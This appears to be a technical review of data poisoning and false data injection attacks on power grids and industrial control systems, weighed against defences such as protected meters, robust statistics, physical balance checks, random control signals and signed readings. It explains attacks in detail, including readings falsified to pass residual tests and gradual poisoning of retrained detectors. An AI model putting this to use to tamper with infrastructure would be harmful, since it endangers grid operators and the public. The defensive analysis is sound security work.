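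In one example, the model predicted too much solar power, so the network's battery didn't store enough energy for the evening and the operator had to limit or interrupt car charging. When the researchers assumed that the operator couldn't limit charging, the scheduling program found no workable plan. They call this a severe security failure, but they didn't simulate whether the network would black out or the operator would find a remedy outside the model.

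The backdoor was hard to find. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data did no better than guessing, and without the trigger the model forecast almost as accurately as a clean one. The paper says the attacker doesn't know the model's design or how the operator trains it, but its method alternates between training the forecasting model and training the program that creates the trigger. This suggests that the attacker controls the training process rather than just having access to an archive.

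### Poisoned power-flow optimisers

Once the generators are running, the operator has to decide how much each should produce. This is the optimal power flow problem, which operators often solve every 15 minutes. If Pᵢ is the output of generator i and Cᵢ its cost, the task is to:

minimise Σ Cᵢ(Pᵢ)

while supply matches demand at every bus, and no generator or line exceeds its limits.

Conventional programs solve this reliably but slowly. A neural network trained on solved examples can calculate generator outputs almost directly from demand, but an attacker could poison those examples. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, tested three such networks on 200 examples from a simulated 200-bus grid. They altered the demand values in the training data to make the networks predict more generation than necessary.

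The networks handled the grid's limits differently. The penalty method discourages violations during training but doesn't rule them out. DC3 calculates a solution, then corrects it in small steps towards the permitted region. LOOP-LC converts every output into one that obeys the limits. In the table, the cost error is the average difference in cost from the best solution, as a proportion of the best solution's cost. The violation is the average distance from the nearest permitted solution.

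| Method | Cost error, clean | Cost error, poisoned | Violation, clean | Violation, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.114 | 2.204 | 0.06 | 29.95 |
| DC3 | 0.017 | 2.773 | 0.10 | 33.26 |
| LOOP-LC | 0.038 | 0.110 | 0 | 0 |

Under poisoning, the penalty method and DC3 had cost errors of more than 200% and produced outputs far outside the permitted region. LOOP-LC's outputs always stayed within the limits, though its cost error nearly tripled. If the physical limits are built into the calculation rather than only learned in training, poisoned data can make electricity more expensive but can't produce outputs that break those limits.

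In this severe attack, the attacker knew the data well, had a rough idea of each network's design and could change demand values by up to 75%. The researchers argue that such changes would be hard to notice because most values in their data set were very small. But a real operator would probably notice if a whole town's recorded demand fell by three quarters.

Agah, Li and Mohammadi mention blackouts as a possible consequence but didn't simulate one. To cause a blackout, a solution from the neural network that violates the grid's limits would have to reach the generators unchecked. Checking a solution against those limits takes far less computation than finding the best one.

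### Controllers designed from poisoned data

Poisoned data can do harm more directly when engineers use it to design a controller. Engineers traditionally design a controller from a mathematical model of the process. In newer, data-driven methods, they run an experiment, record how the process responds and calculate the controller straight from the record. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* proves that someone who can rewrite that record can make every controller of a common type fail, provided the engineers design it to stabilise the process shown in the data.

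Let x be how far the process is from its target and u the control action. The process follows

next x = Ax + Bu

and the controller applies u = Kx, so the next x is (A + BK)x. With a single variable, the controller works if A + BK lies between −1 and 1, because the deviation then shrinks at every step.

The attacker falsifies the record so that A appears to be A + δ. If A = 0.9, B = 1 and δ = −2, A appears to be −1.1. An engineer might then choose K = 1.1, which appears to remove any deviation in one step. In the real process, A + BK is 0.9 + 1.1 = 2, so a deviation of 1 grows to 2, then 4, then 8. Any K that puts the apparent value of A + BK between −1 and 1 puts the real value between 1 and 3, so deviations would still grow.

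The proof extends this to processes with several variables, where the eigenvalues of A + BK, numbers that describe how fast each pattern of deviation grows or shrinks, take the place of the single value. Each real eigenvalue λ equals the apparent eigenvalue λ̃ minus δ. The engineer makes sure that |λ̃| is less than 1, so:

|λ| ≥ |δ| − |λ̃| > |δ| − 1

If |δ| is at least 2, every eigenvalue of the real process has a magnitude greater than 1, so the process is unstable. If |δ| is smaller, at least one controller would stabilise both the false process and the real one. A weaker attack is therefore not guaranteed to succeed, but it still could if the engineer chooses a different controller.

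The attacker doesn't need to know A, B or the design method. The other assumptions are more demanding. The process must be linear, sensors must measure its entire state, and the attacker must be able to read the experiment's record and replace all the state measurements in it. The researchers simulated a chemical reactor with four state variables. The design program reported that it had found a stabilising controller, but the simulated reactor then moved further and further from its target. Moderate measurement noise didn't prevent this.

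The falsified record may be easier to spot than the proof suggests. In the one-variable example with no control action, the real deviation would shrink smoothly from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81, while the false record would show 1, −1.1, 1.21, changing sign at each step and growing. In the reactor simulation, too, the false measurements grew exponentially and soon bore little resemblance to the true ones. The researchers call the attack difficult to detect because the false record obeys the equations of a possible process, but an engineer who knows roughly how the reactor behaves would see that the record describes a different process.

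The paper also describes a version without this growth, for data stored as separate before-and-after pairs, in which the attacker changes only the "after" values. But if the pairs come from one continuous experiment, each "after" should equal the next "before", so a simple comparison would expose the change.

The simulated reactor had no safety limits, so its deviation could grow indefinitely. In a real plant with an independent safety system, an unstable controller would probably push some measurement past its limit soon after engineers switched it on. The safety system would then shut down the plant, most likely during testing, when people are watching the new controller closely and can still switch back to the old one.

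## What checking the data alone cannot reveal

An engineer who knows how the reactor behaves could recognise a falsified record if it described a process unlike the real one. Without that outside knowledge, the only check is whether the data agree with one another, and an attacker who changes several values together can make them agree. Power-grid researchers worked out the limits of this check for live measurements in 2009, and control researchers proved a similar limit for poisoned records in 2026.

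### How a grid operator checks meter readings

A grid operator needs to know the voltage angle at each bus to run the grid safely. This angle is how far the alternating voltage there runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a chosen reference bus. Differences between these angles drive power along the lines. Control centres have traditionally calculated the angles instead of measuring them. Meters report power flows, and a program finds the angles that best fit the readings, a process called state estimation. Other programs use the result, for example to check whether the grid would survive losing a generator.

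In a simplified version known as the DC model, the readings depend on the angles in a linear way:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x the list of n unknown angles and e the random error of the meters. The matrix H gives the readings that any set of angles would produce, and it follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Grids have more meters than unknowns, so the readings partly check one another. If all the meters are equally accurate, the best-fitting estimate is:

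x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

A broken meter usually disagrees with the others, which makes the residual, z − Hx̂, large. The control centre therefore raises an alarm when the residual's overall size exceeds a threshold τ. This method involves no machine learning; operators use statistical theory to predict how large the residual should be from ordinary meter error, then choose τ to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

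### False readings that agree with one another

The weakness of this test is the subject of Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. They considered an attacker who picks any error c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual doesn't change. The false readings are the ones the meters would have given if the grid's true state had been x + c.

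A small example shows the effect. Suppose two identical lines run side by side and each carries x megawatts. One meter measures each line and a third measures the total, so H = (1, 1, 2). The readings are 5.0, 5.1 and 10.0, and least squares gives:

x̂ = (1 × 5.0 + 1 × 5.1 + 2 × 10.0) / (1² + 1² + 2²) = 30.1 / 6 ≈ 5.017

The table compares these readings with three attempts to falsify them. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared residuals.

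| Falsified meters | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0, 5.1, 10.0 | 5.017 | −0.017, 0.083, −0.033 | 0.091 |
| All three, by 1, 1 and 2 | 6.0, 6.1, 12.0 | 6.017 | −0.017, 0.083, −0.033 | 0.091 |
| First only, by 1 | 6.0, 5.1, 10.0 | 5.183 | 0.817, −0.083, −0.367 | 0.899 |
| First and third, by 1 and 2 | 6.0, 5.1, 12.0 | 5.850 | 0.150, −0.750, 0.300 | 0.822 |

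A threshold of 0.3 would catch the last two attempts, but no threshold could catch the attack on all three meters without also flagging the true readings, because both produce the same residuals.

In the last row, the attacker can't change the second meter's reading. Every hidden attack of the form Hc adds c to that reading, so c must be zero and no such attack is possible. The attacker could still cause a smaller error while keeping the residual below the threshold.

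In the last row, the largest residual belongs to the second meter, the only one with a genuine reading. A long-standing way to clean up bad data is to delete the reading with the largest scaled residual and estimate again. Here that would leave 6.0 and 12.0, which agree perfectly on the false value of 6. As Liu and colleagues explain, engineers already knew that related errors can make a good reading look like the worst one. An operator who protects a meter should therefore make sure the program never discards its reading.

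### What the attacker needs

The attacker must control enough meters. Liu and colleagues proved that any m − n + 1 meters are always enough for some hidden attack. That means all three meters in the example, and 824 of the 1,122 meters in their largest simulated grid, which has 300 buses.

Controlling that many meters guarantees that a hidden attack is possible, whichever meters they are, but an attacker usually needs far fewer. In the 300-bus grid, a random 30% of the meters allowed a hidden attack in about 60% of trials, and 40% nearly always did. In the 118-bus grid, about 60% of the meters were needed before an attack was almost always possible. An attacker free to choose the weakest spot needed only four meters in the test grids. A bus connected by a single line is an obvious candidate, because shifting its angle changes only four readings: one at each end of the line and the net power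 at each of the two buses it joins. Putting a specific error into one chosen angle usually took ten meters in the 300-bus grid.

The attacker must also know H. Power companies normally keep the details of their grids secret, though Liu and colleagues warn that commercial maps and satellite photographs reveal some of them. Partial knowledge can be worse for the attacker than none. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026), the easiest attacker to detect knew part of the layout and so made large changes that weren't fully consistent with each other.

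Later researchers looked for ways around this requirement. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (Reda, Anwar and Mahmood, 2021) distinguishes attacks that use the grid's layout from "blind" ones that rely on data. According to *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can infer H from correlations in past measurements, but the estimate is worse if the history is short, inaccurate or out of date. This gives operators a reason besides Cary and Cebul's to keep intruders from reading the historian.

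*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic attacker in this group. The attacker has no model of the grid and can read and change only the compromised sensors, which make up 10% to 100% of those installed. A neural network learns approximate relationships from these sensors' past readings and uses them to generate the changes. In a simulated 300-bus grid, the false data passed one standard residual test 83% of the time and another 86%.

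Those rates are high, but the attack isn't strictly hidden, because a falsified reading may disagree with an uncompromised meter nearby. If each set of readings were an independent test with an 83% chance of passing, only about one attack in six would pass ten in a row. Successive readings are probably not independent, so the true figure could be higher.

The linear model is the least important assumption, because a fully informed attacker can instead use the nonlinear equations that describe real power flows. Hoque and colleagues found that attacks designed with the linear model tend to trigger a nonlinear residual test unless the attacker knows at least half of the grid's layout. In a simulated 14-bus grid, an attack designed with the nonlinear equations shifted one angle by 4° while the test statistic stayed at 43.6. In a 118-bus grid, a similar shift left the statistic at 417, below the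 threshold of 539.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) cites one exception, an earlier experiment on a state-of-the-art control-centre estimator in which an attack pushed an estimate off by more than 50% of its nominal value without triggering an alarm. Whether an error like that would cause a blackout depends on what the operator does next, which Liu, Ning and Reiter didn't simulate.

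### Protecting enough meters

The honest second meter in the example suggests a defence. Suppose the operator secures a set of meters so well that nobody can falsify them. Write H_P for the rows of H that belong to those meters. A hidden attack must leave their readings alone, so it has to satisfy:

H_P c = 0

If the secured meters alone can determine every angle, the only solution is c = 0 and no hidden attack exists. Otherwise, a nonzero c also satisfies the equation, and an attacker who controls the remaining meters can use it. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* therefore concludes that protecting a basic set of measurements, just enough to determine the whole state, is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks.

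Bi and Zhang give an example with five buses, where bus 1 is the reference and the other four angles are unknown. Four meters measure the lines that connect the buses in the order 1, 2, 4, 5, 3, and two more measure the net power entering buses 3 and 4. Securing the four line meters is enough to protect all four angles, because each meter ties one more bus to the one before it, starting from the reference. If the meter between buses 4 and 5 is not secured, an attacker who can also tamper with the two power meters can shift the angles at buses 5 and 3 together.

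This defense requires one protected meter for every unknown angle. The 300-bus test grid would need 299, more than a quarter of all its meters. Each protected meter needs guards, cameras or tamper-proof communications.

Operators with less money can protect only the angles that matter most, such as those at heavily loaded buses. Finding the cheapest set of meters to secure is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Bi and Zhang found that an approximate method took seconds on a 300-bus grid, where an exact one might take days, and its results were nearly as good. Securing the meters in a random order could leave most of the angles exposed for much of a long project. The other option in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* is to check chosen angles independently, for example by measuring them directly.

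### When the model also comes from the data

A grid operator at least knows H, which determines how the sensor readings should relate to one another, so a single false reading stands out. A learning system has to work out those relationships from records that someone may already have falsified. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves how much difference this makes.

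In one scenario, engineers design a controller from a recorded experiment. The control inputs and some sensor records are in protected storage, but an attacker who knows everything about the process can rewrite the unprotected sensor records at will. The attacker in the earlier work on destabilised controllers had to replace every measurement of the process, but here a single unprotected sensor is enough to rule out any guarantee of detection.

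Suppose a plant's tank level records are protected but its pressure records are not. At one moment the level is 50 and the recorded pressure is 30. The true pressure might be 30, or it might be 80, with an attacker subtracting the level from every pressure reading. The engineers get the same file either way, and the plant obeys consistent physical laws in both cases. Any program that examines only the file must give the same answer in both cases, so if it accepts the honest record, it also accepts the poisoned one.

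More sensors don't solve the problem, even if the engineers know that the attacker can falsify only one. Extra meters can reveal which reading is wrong in a grid with a known H, but here the engineers don't know how the sensors should relate to one another, so they have nothing to check the relationship in the file against.

The unprotected records can't rule out any process that fits the protected ones, because some attack could explain any mismatch. If engineers want a controller with a guarantee that holds under every possible attack, they can do no better than to design it from the protected data alone. They also can't guarantee from the file that an unprotected measurement, such as the pressure, will stay within its safety limit. Shinohara and colleagues recommend protecting the records of every measurement that has such a limit.

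These proofs concern what can be guaranteed, not what usually happens. Engineers who know roughly what pressure a tank of that depth should produce could immediately reject the second explanation, and unprotected data can still be useful when an attack is unlikely. The proofs show only that confidence in such data has to come from outside the file.

The proposed remedy, Secure DeePC, uses live measurements to find and repair the corrupted records. At first the controller uses only the protected records and ignores the limits on unprotected sensors. It adds a tiny random signal to its commands so that the process varies enough for the controller to learn how it works. From the live readings, the controller learns a formula for calculating each unprotected sensor's value using recent commands and the protected sensors. It applies that formula to the old protected records to rebuild what the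 unprotected sensors should have recorded, and any difference between the rebuilt and stored values is the attack. The controller then switches to the repaired data and enforces all the limits.

Shinohara and colleagues tested Secure DeePC on a simulated cart balancing a pendulum. Records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle were protected, but an attacker had falsified the cart's speed records. An ordinary data-driven controller lost control in all 20 trials. A controller using only the protected data followed its target well but exceeded the speed limit. Secure DeePC exceeded the limit slightly at the start and then stayed within it.

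The method relies on linear behaviour, noise-free measurements and protected sensors that together reveal the whole state of the process. Most importantly, the live readings have to be true, so the method suits defence against an attack on an archive, where the sensors still work properly. If the attacker controlled the speed sensor, the controller would learn a false formula and could use it to "repair" correct records.

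### Generated attacks that are too clean

An attacker who doesn't know H may train a neural network on past measurements and use it to generate a complete set of false readings. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) found in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* that such readings often fit together too well. In the two-line example, a network might produce 6.0, 6.0 and 12.0. The residual would be zero, but real meters almost never agree exactly.

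These networks are commonly trained to minimize squared error, which they do best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. A meter's random error is unpredictable, so the network largely averages it away. The usual residual test does not detect the missing random error, because it raises an alarm only when the residual is too large.

Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower threshold to the usual test and set both thresholds from normal data. They tried this on three kinds of generated attack in simulated 14-bus and 118-bus grids, using the nonlinear model. The typical test statistic under attack was 4 to 44 times smaller than normal. The usual test caught at most 5% of the attacks, which is about its false alarm rate. With two thresholds, the test caught 89% to 93% of attacks in the smaller grid and 99% in the larger, with false alarms on about 4% of normal readings.

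Three standard anomaly detectors, applied to the same residuals, caught no more than 6%, because they flag cases far from the normal ones and these residuals were unusually close to the centre. Stopping the network's training early, before it had removed so much noise, did not let the attacker reliably evade both the usual test and the two-sided test. At every stage where the usual test was nearly useless, the two-sided test still caught at least 73%.

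The 2009 result still holds. An attacker who adds Hc to genuine readings keeps the genuine meter error, so the residual is neither too large nor too small, as the second row of the table shows. The generated attacks replace the readings and lose that error. The new test detects this flaw in one way of producing false data. It would probably be less useful against the attack that Islam and colleagues designed, which also adds its changes to real readings.

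Even against generated attacks, the check may not remain as effective. Detection fell to between 70% and 88% when the meter noise didn't follow the usual bell curve or was correlated between meters. Liu, Wu and Liu also didn't consider attackers who know about the test and add realistic noise back into the data. Still, the check needs almost no extra computation, since the control centre already calculates the statistic, and it makes attacks harder for those who lack a model of the grid.

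### What other observations add

Hoque and colleagues compared what detectors can find in different kinds of data from a simulated 14-bus grid. One attack changed the pattern of network messages, another changed measurements crudely, and the third used a hidden injection, a = Hc. The table gives the share of each attack's cases that the detector flagged. It also flagged about 6% of normal cases, so a score of 0.06 is no better than chance.

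| Data examined | Changed messages | Crude false values | Hidden injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Residuals | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

A more powerful detector wouldn't improve the last column, because neither kind of data contains any trace of the attack. The network data in this test were simulated, but results were similar with recordings of real control traffic. There, a detector that examined only message headers and timing found 87% to 98% of attacks that replayed or blocked messages, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the values inside the messages.

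To find hidden injections, Hoque and colleagues looked beyond a single set of readings. The false state x + c is physically possible, but it may be unusual for this grid or seem to arise too suddenly. One of their tests forecasts each estimate from the previous ones and raises an alarm if the errors build up. The other learns how the angles normally vary together and measures how far a new estimate departs from those patterns. The table shows the share of hidden attacks that each test detected when the attacker shifted one angle gradually.

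| Shift per step | Forecast test, 14 buses | Pattern test, 14 buses | Forecast test, 118 buses | Pattern test, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05° | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.02° | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

A slow enough shift evades the forecast test because the forecasts adapt to it, much as a retrained detector adapts to gradual poisoning. The pattern test responds to the total shift, not its speed, so it performed better against slow attacks, although it missed about half of the slowest ones in the larger grid.

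Both tests can detect attacks that leave the residual unchanged because they use information that the residual test ignores. The 2009 result covers a single set of readings and a test that accepts every physically possible state, however unusual. An attacker could still evade the pattern test by shifting several angles together in a normal pattern. This restricts the attacker's choice of damage because, by Hoque and colleagues' calculation, an average of 88% of a shift in a single angle, measured by its squared size, falls outside the normal patterns. Their simulated loads may also vary more regularly than real ones, which would make the normal patterns look clearer than they are.

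An attacker can also adapt to a detector that learns from examples. Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest on normal readings and hidden injections, and it scored an F1 of 0.97. When the attacker searched for injections that this detector would accept, the score fell to 0.33, although every false state still satisfied the grid's equations.

The pattern test raises the problem of poisoning again, because it must learn what is normal from past estimates. In these experiments, those estimates were free of attacks. The test uses PCA, which withstood stray attack readings in the SWaT benchmark, but an attacker who added the planned shift to months of stored estimates might cause the test to treat that shift as normal.

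## Methods for detecting and validating sensor data

Like every detector that retrains on plant data, the pattern test can be corrupted by falsified readings. The cheapest defences leave this weakness in place but make it slow and awkward to exploit. Others compare the readings with something that falsified data cannot change, such as the width of a tank.

### Making the detector harder to retrain

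Kravchik and colleagues tried several changes to their autoencoder. The simplest was a lower detection threshold, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps. In SWaT attack 7, in which the LIT-301 reading jumps very high, the attacker needed more and more poisoned samples as the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.2. Below a certain threshold, which depended on the length of the input sequence, the attacker couldn't hide the attack.

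Even a threshold of 0.05 caused no false alarms on the records from SWaT, but those records cover only eleven days at one small plant. Over a year, drift would increase the residuals, and a threshold that low might cause frequent false alarms. Operators could run the detector on a year of records from their own plant and choose the lowest threshold that gives a tolerable number of false alarms.

Longer input sequences also help, because a false reading then has to fit a longer stretch of the plant's behaviour, though the benefit varied greatly between attacks. They make the detector slightly less accurate, with the average F1 across all the SWaT attacks falling from 0.846 for single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40 readings. Kravchik and colleagues report a fall of 2 to 4%, but their scores give 1.8 to 2.6%.

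The team also ran two detectors side by side, one using sequences of 2 readings and the other sequences of 22. Either detector could raise an alert, so the poison had to get past both. The table gives the number of poisoned samples needed to hide two attacks on artificial signals. The attacks raised one signal by 0.4 and 0.5 of its normal range, respectively.

| Detector | Attack of 0.4 | Attack of 0.5 |
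|---|---|---|
| Length 2 alone | 5 | 8 |
| Length 22 alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

The attacks still succeeded, but 62 samples is about six times the size of the original training set. The attacker knew about both detectors, which makes this a fairer test than most, but the researchers didn't test the pair on real plant data or report its false alarms. If each detector raised a false alarm on 1% of days, and never on the same day, the pair would raise one on 2% of days.

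Two different kinds of detector might resist poisoning better than two autoencoders. In the tests, poison designed for the autoencoder never worked against a convolutional network, but the tests didn't include poison designed for both at once.

### Testing a new detector before using it

An operator can also check each retrained detector before putting it into service. This requires a reference set of trusted records from a period when engineers were watching the plant closely. The operator should store this set where neither the historian nor its users can alter it.

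The reference set needs examples of attacks as well as normal operation. Kravchik and colleagues' attacker made sure that the poisoned detector raised no alerts on normal data, so it would pass a test that used only such data. Engineers can create attack examples by inserting false levels into the trusted records. If the old detector flagged a tank level of 60 and the new one accepts it, the engineers can reject the new one and examine its training data.

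Engineers should compare the results for each attack separately. In Nijsse and colleagues' federated experiment, overall F1 barely changed while recall on the chosen attacks fell. The test still covers only attacks that somebody thought to include. Engineers also have to update the reference set whenever they alter the plant, and each update gives an attacker another chance to insert false data.

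Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes a related defence for a spam filter called Reject On Negative Impact, which rejects training data that makes the filter perform worse. Gradual poisoning could defeat a rule like this if the rule compared each new detector only with the previous one, because no single step does much damage.

A limit on total drift avoids that problem by comparing each new detector with the original. In the earlier toy example, each retraining moved the mean by only 0.5. Suppose the operator rejects any update that takes the mean more than 3 from its original value of 50. The attacker can then raise the mean no higher than 53, where the detector accepts readings up to 55, so the planned reading of 60 still raises an alert.

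Testing the toy detector on known normal readings would stop the attack even earlier, because after the fifth retraining the detector would raise an alert at a true level of 50. Kloft and Laskov analysed a similar precaution, in which the detector stops learning when false alarms become too frequent, and found that it greatly reduces what an attacker can achieve. A plant would have to use stored readings to detect these false alarms, because a falsified level sensor supplies no genuine ones.

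Harmless changes can also trigger any drift limit, and an engineer then has to inspect the plant and approve a new baseline. If the software resets the baseline automatically, the limit gives no protection, because an attacker can wait for the reset and continue.

The last layer of Kravchik and colleagues' autoencoder couldn't reproduce the most extreme false readings, which acted as a crude limit on drift. The range it allowed was still twice as wide as the normal range, leaving plenty of room for a damaging false level.

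A detector's security also depends on which old data it discards. A detector with a fixed memory has to discard one reading for each new one. To preserve variety, it can discard the old reading most similar to the new one. Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 starting points and 500 attack points, and the attacker moved the detector at a steady rate, which was faster when the data had more dimensions. With many dimensions, the rule was less secure than updating an average, so it would be a poor choice for a plant with dozens of sensors.

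### Removing suspect data and using robust statistics

Most work on robust defences for anomaly detectors goes back to *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), which studied a detector that monitors traffic on an internet backbone. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns of traffic, which it treated as normal. The data came from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes. Nelson's thesis describes the experiments in detail.

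An attacker who plans to flood one route with traffic can first send junk traffic along it. This makes the route's traffic vary more, so PCA treats large swings there as normal and the later flood is less likely to raise an alert.

Removing suspicious data didn't prevent this. In one experiment, each week the operator deleted everything the detector had flagged and retrained it on the rest. The attacker started with a little junk traffic and increased it by a fixed percentage every week. With weekly increases of 5% or 15%, the detector missed significantly more floods within a few weeks. Increases of 1% or 2% took much longer to have an effect but were harder to notice. As in the toy example, the damage came from data the detector hadn't flagged.

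An operator could use a separate filter to decide which readings to delete, but an attacker who knows how the filter works can adapt. If it removes isolated readings, for example, the attacker can place false readings close together. Filters also delete genuine readings from rare events, such as a storm or an emergency pump start, and the retrained detector may then raise a false alarm the next time one happens.

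ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues developed, keeps the suspect data but limits its influence. Ordinary PCA measures variation by the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead:

MAD = the median of |rᵢ − the median of all r|

The readings 49, 50, 50, 51 and 90 have a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of about 17.9, almost entirely because of the 90. Their median is 50, and their distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 40, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives about 1.5, which is comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. An attacker would have to control about half the data to make the MAD arbitrarily large.

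Robust statistics also protect the detection threshold. If the operator sets the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of past residuals, poisoned data can raise both, and therefore the threshold. ANTIDOTE instead calculates the threshold from the median and median absolute deviation of the residuals.

On clean data, ANTIDOTE and ordinary PCA performed about equally well. With 10% junk traffic, PCA became significantly worse at telling floods from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE was only slightly affected. The best-informed attacker in these experiments knew all the traffic on the network but designed the junk traffic to mislead ordinary PCA. An attacker who designed the junk traffic to mislead ANTIDOTE might have done better.

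Robust statistics suit an archive in which a small share of the records is false, though they are no guarantee even there. In the SWaT benchmark, the F1 score of the detector that ignores extreme readings still fell by up to 0.126. Robust statistics are much less useful against an attacker who controls a sensor, because every new reading from that sensor is then false.

Suppose a detector stores the last ten weekly averages of a tank level, all initially 50, and accepts any new value within 2 of their centre. The attacker always reports the highest level that will pass. The table compares the results when the centre is the mean and when it is the median.

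| Weeks of false readings | Centre, using the mean | Centre, using the median |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| 24 | 58.2 | 58.0 |

Either way, the detector accepts a reading of 60 after 24 weeks. But the median protects against a short attack. If an engineer replaces the sensor after four weeks, the false values gradually drop out of the memory without ever moving the median.

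### Checking readings against physics

Some checks need no training data. Water that enters a tank and doesn't leave must raise the level, so:

rise in level per hour = (inflow − outflow) / area of the tank

If a tank with an area of 1 square metre has a measured inflow of 2.0 cubic metres an hour and a measured outflow of 1.5, its level should rise by 0.5 metres an hour. If the level sensor reports a falling level, either at least one reading is wrong or the tank is leaking. The operator can't tell from the mass balance alone whether there is a leak or which reading is wrong.

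The table shows what happens when an attacker falsifies the flow readings too. In every row, the real level is rising by 0.5 metres an hour.

| False readings | Reported inflow | Reported outflow | Change implied by the flows | Reported change in level | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Level | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Level and outflow | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
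| Level and both flows | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

An attacker who controls both the level sensor and the outflow meter can make their readings agree while the tank overflows. Power grids have the same weakness, because false meter readings can all be consistent with the same false state of the grid.

The operator can respond by extending the check to more measurements. The outflow from one tank is usually the inflow to the next, so a second meter downstream should also read 2.5. If the attacker falsifies that reading too, the next tank's level has to match it. A pump's electricity use also indicates how much water it is moving. The attacker has to falsify each added measurement, and some may be taken in other buildings.

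Meter readings differ slightly even without an attack. If each flow meter can be wrong by 1%, their combined error can reach 0.02 + 0.015 = 0.035 cubic metres an hour. The operator therefore has to tolerate a gap of 3.5 centimetres an hour between the reported water level and the level calculated from the flows, and an attacker who stays within that tolerance can build up an error of 84 centimetres in a day. Averaging over a longer period doesn't help if the meters are always wrong in the same direction. A float switch at a known height would help, because the reported level has to match that height when the water reaches the switch.

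The water balance still readily catches some attacks that a poisoned detector misses. In SWaT attack 3, the false reading from LIT-101 rises by 1 millimetre every second, or 3.6 metres an hour. One or two poisoned samples were enough to hide this from the autoencoder at its usual threshold. In the example tank, a real rise that fast would require 3.6 cubic metres of extra water an hour, almost twice the entire inflow.

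Retraining can't weaken the balance as long as the tank's area comes from a drawing or a tape measure. If engineers estimate the area from old records, a poisoned archive could give them the wrong value. Someone also has to write and maintain an equation for each tank, and unmetered flows, such as water used to clean filters, will cause false alarms. Many useful predictions, such as when a pump will wear out, have no simple equation, which is one reason plants use machine learning.

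### Adding small random control signals

In a replay attack, the attacker records real sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back while damaging the plant. If the recording includes a tank's level, inflow and outflow, the replayed readings pass a mass-balance check and resemble the data an anomaly detector was trained on.

In 2009, the control researchers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to detect old sensor recordings passed off as live data. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands, and live readings have to show its effect. Recorded readings show the effects of earlier random signals, which don't match the new ones.

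In the example tank, suppose the controller randomly raises or lowers the inflow by 3% every minute. That is 1 litre a minute, so the level ends each minute 1 millimetre higher or lower than it otherwise would. Write s = +1 when the controller raises the inflow and s = −1 when it lowers it. Write d for the measured change in level minus the change expected without the random signal. Then:

average of s × d ≈ 1 mm for honest readings, and ≈ 0 for a recording

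If measurement noise makes d uncertain by about 5 millimetres, one minute of data is not enough. The uncertainty in the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings, so after 400 minutes it is 5/√400 = 0.25 millimetres. If the operator raises an alarm whenever the average is below 0.5 millimetres, the test catches about 98% of recordings, and about 2% of tests on honest readings give a false alarm. Doubling the random signal would cut the wait from 400 minutes to 100.

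A stronger signal also disturbs the process more and wears out valves faster. These effects are the method's main drawback, and they continue even when no one is attacking.

The method is poorly suited to detecting gradual poisoning. An attacker who controls the sensor can add a slowly growing amount to the true level. The false reading still moves by 1 millimetre in the right direction every minute, so it passes the test. An attacker who can read the controller's commands and has a good model of the plant could also calculate the expected response and fake it.

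The method might be more useful for checking archived readings. If the plant keeps its random signals in protected storage, engineers could test old readings against them before retraining. Weeks of readings that an intruder had invented or copied from another month would fail the test.

### Signed readings and recorded origin

A sensor signs a reading by using a secret key to calculate a short code from the reading, the time and a serial number. If someone alters any of these, the code no longer matches. The time stops an attacker from passing off an old reading as new, and gaps in the serial numbers reveal deleted readings.

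Signatures work well against an intruder who edits the historian. They can also protect training files if each file includes a record of which sensors supplied the data, who exported it and which program processed it. An engineer can then check that the file matches the original signed readings.

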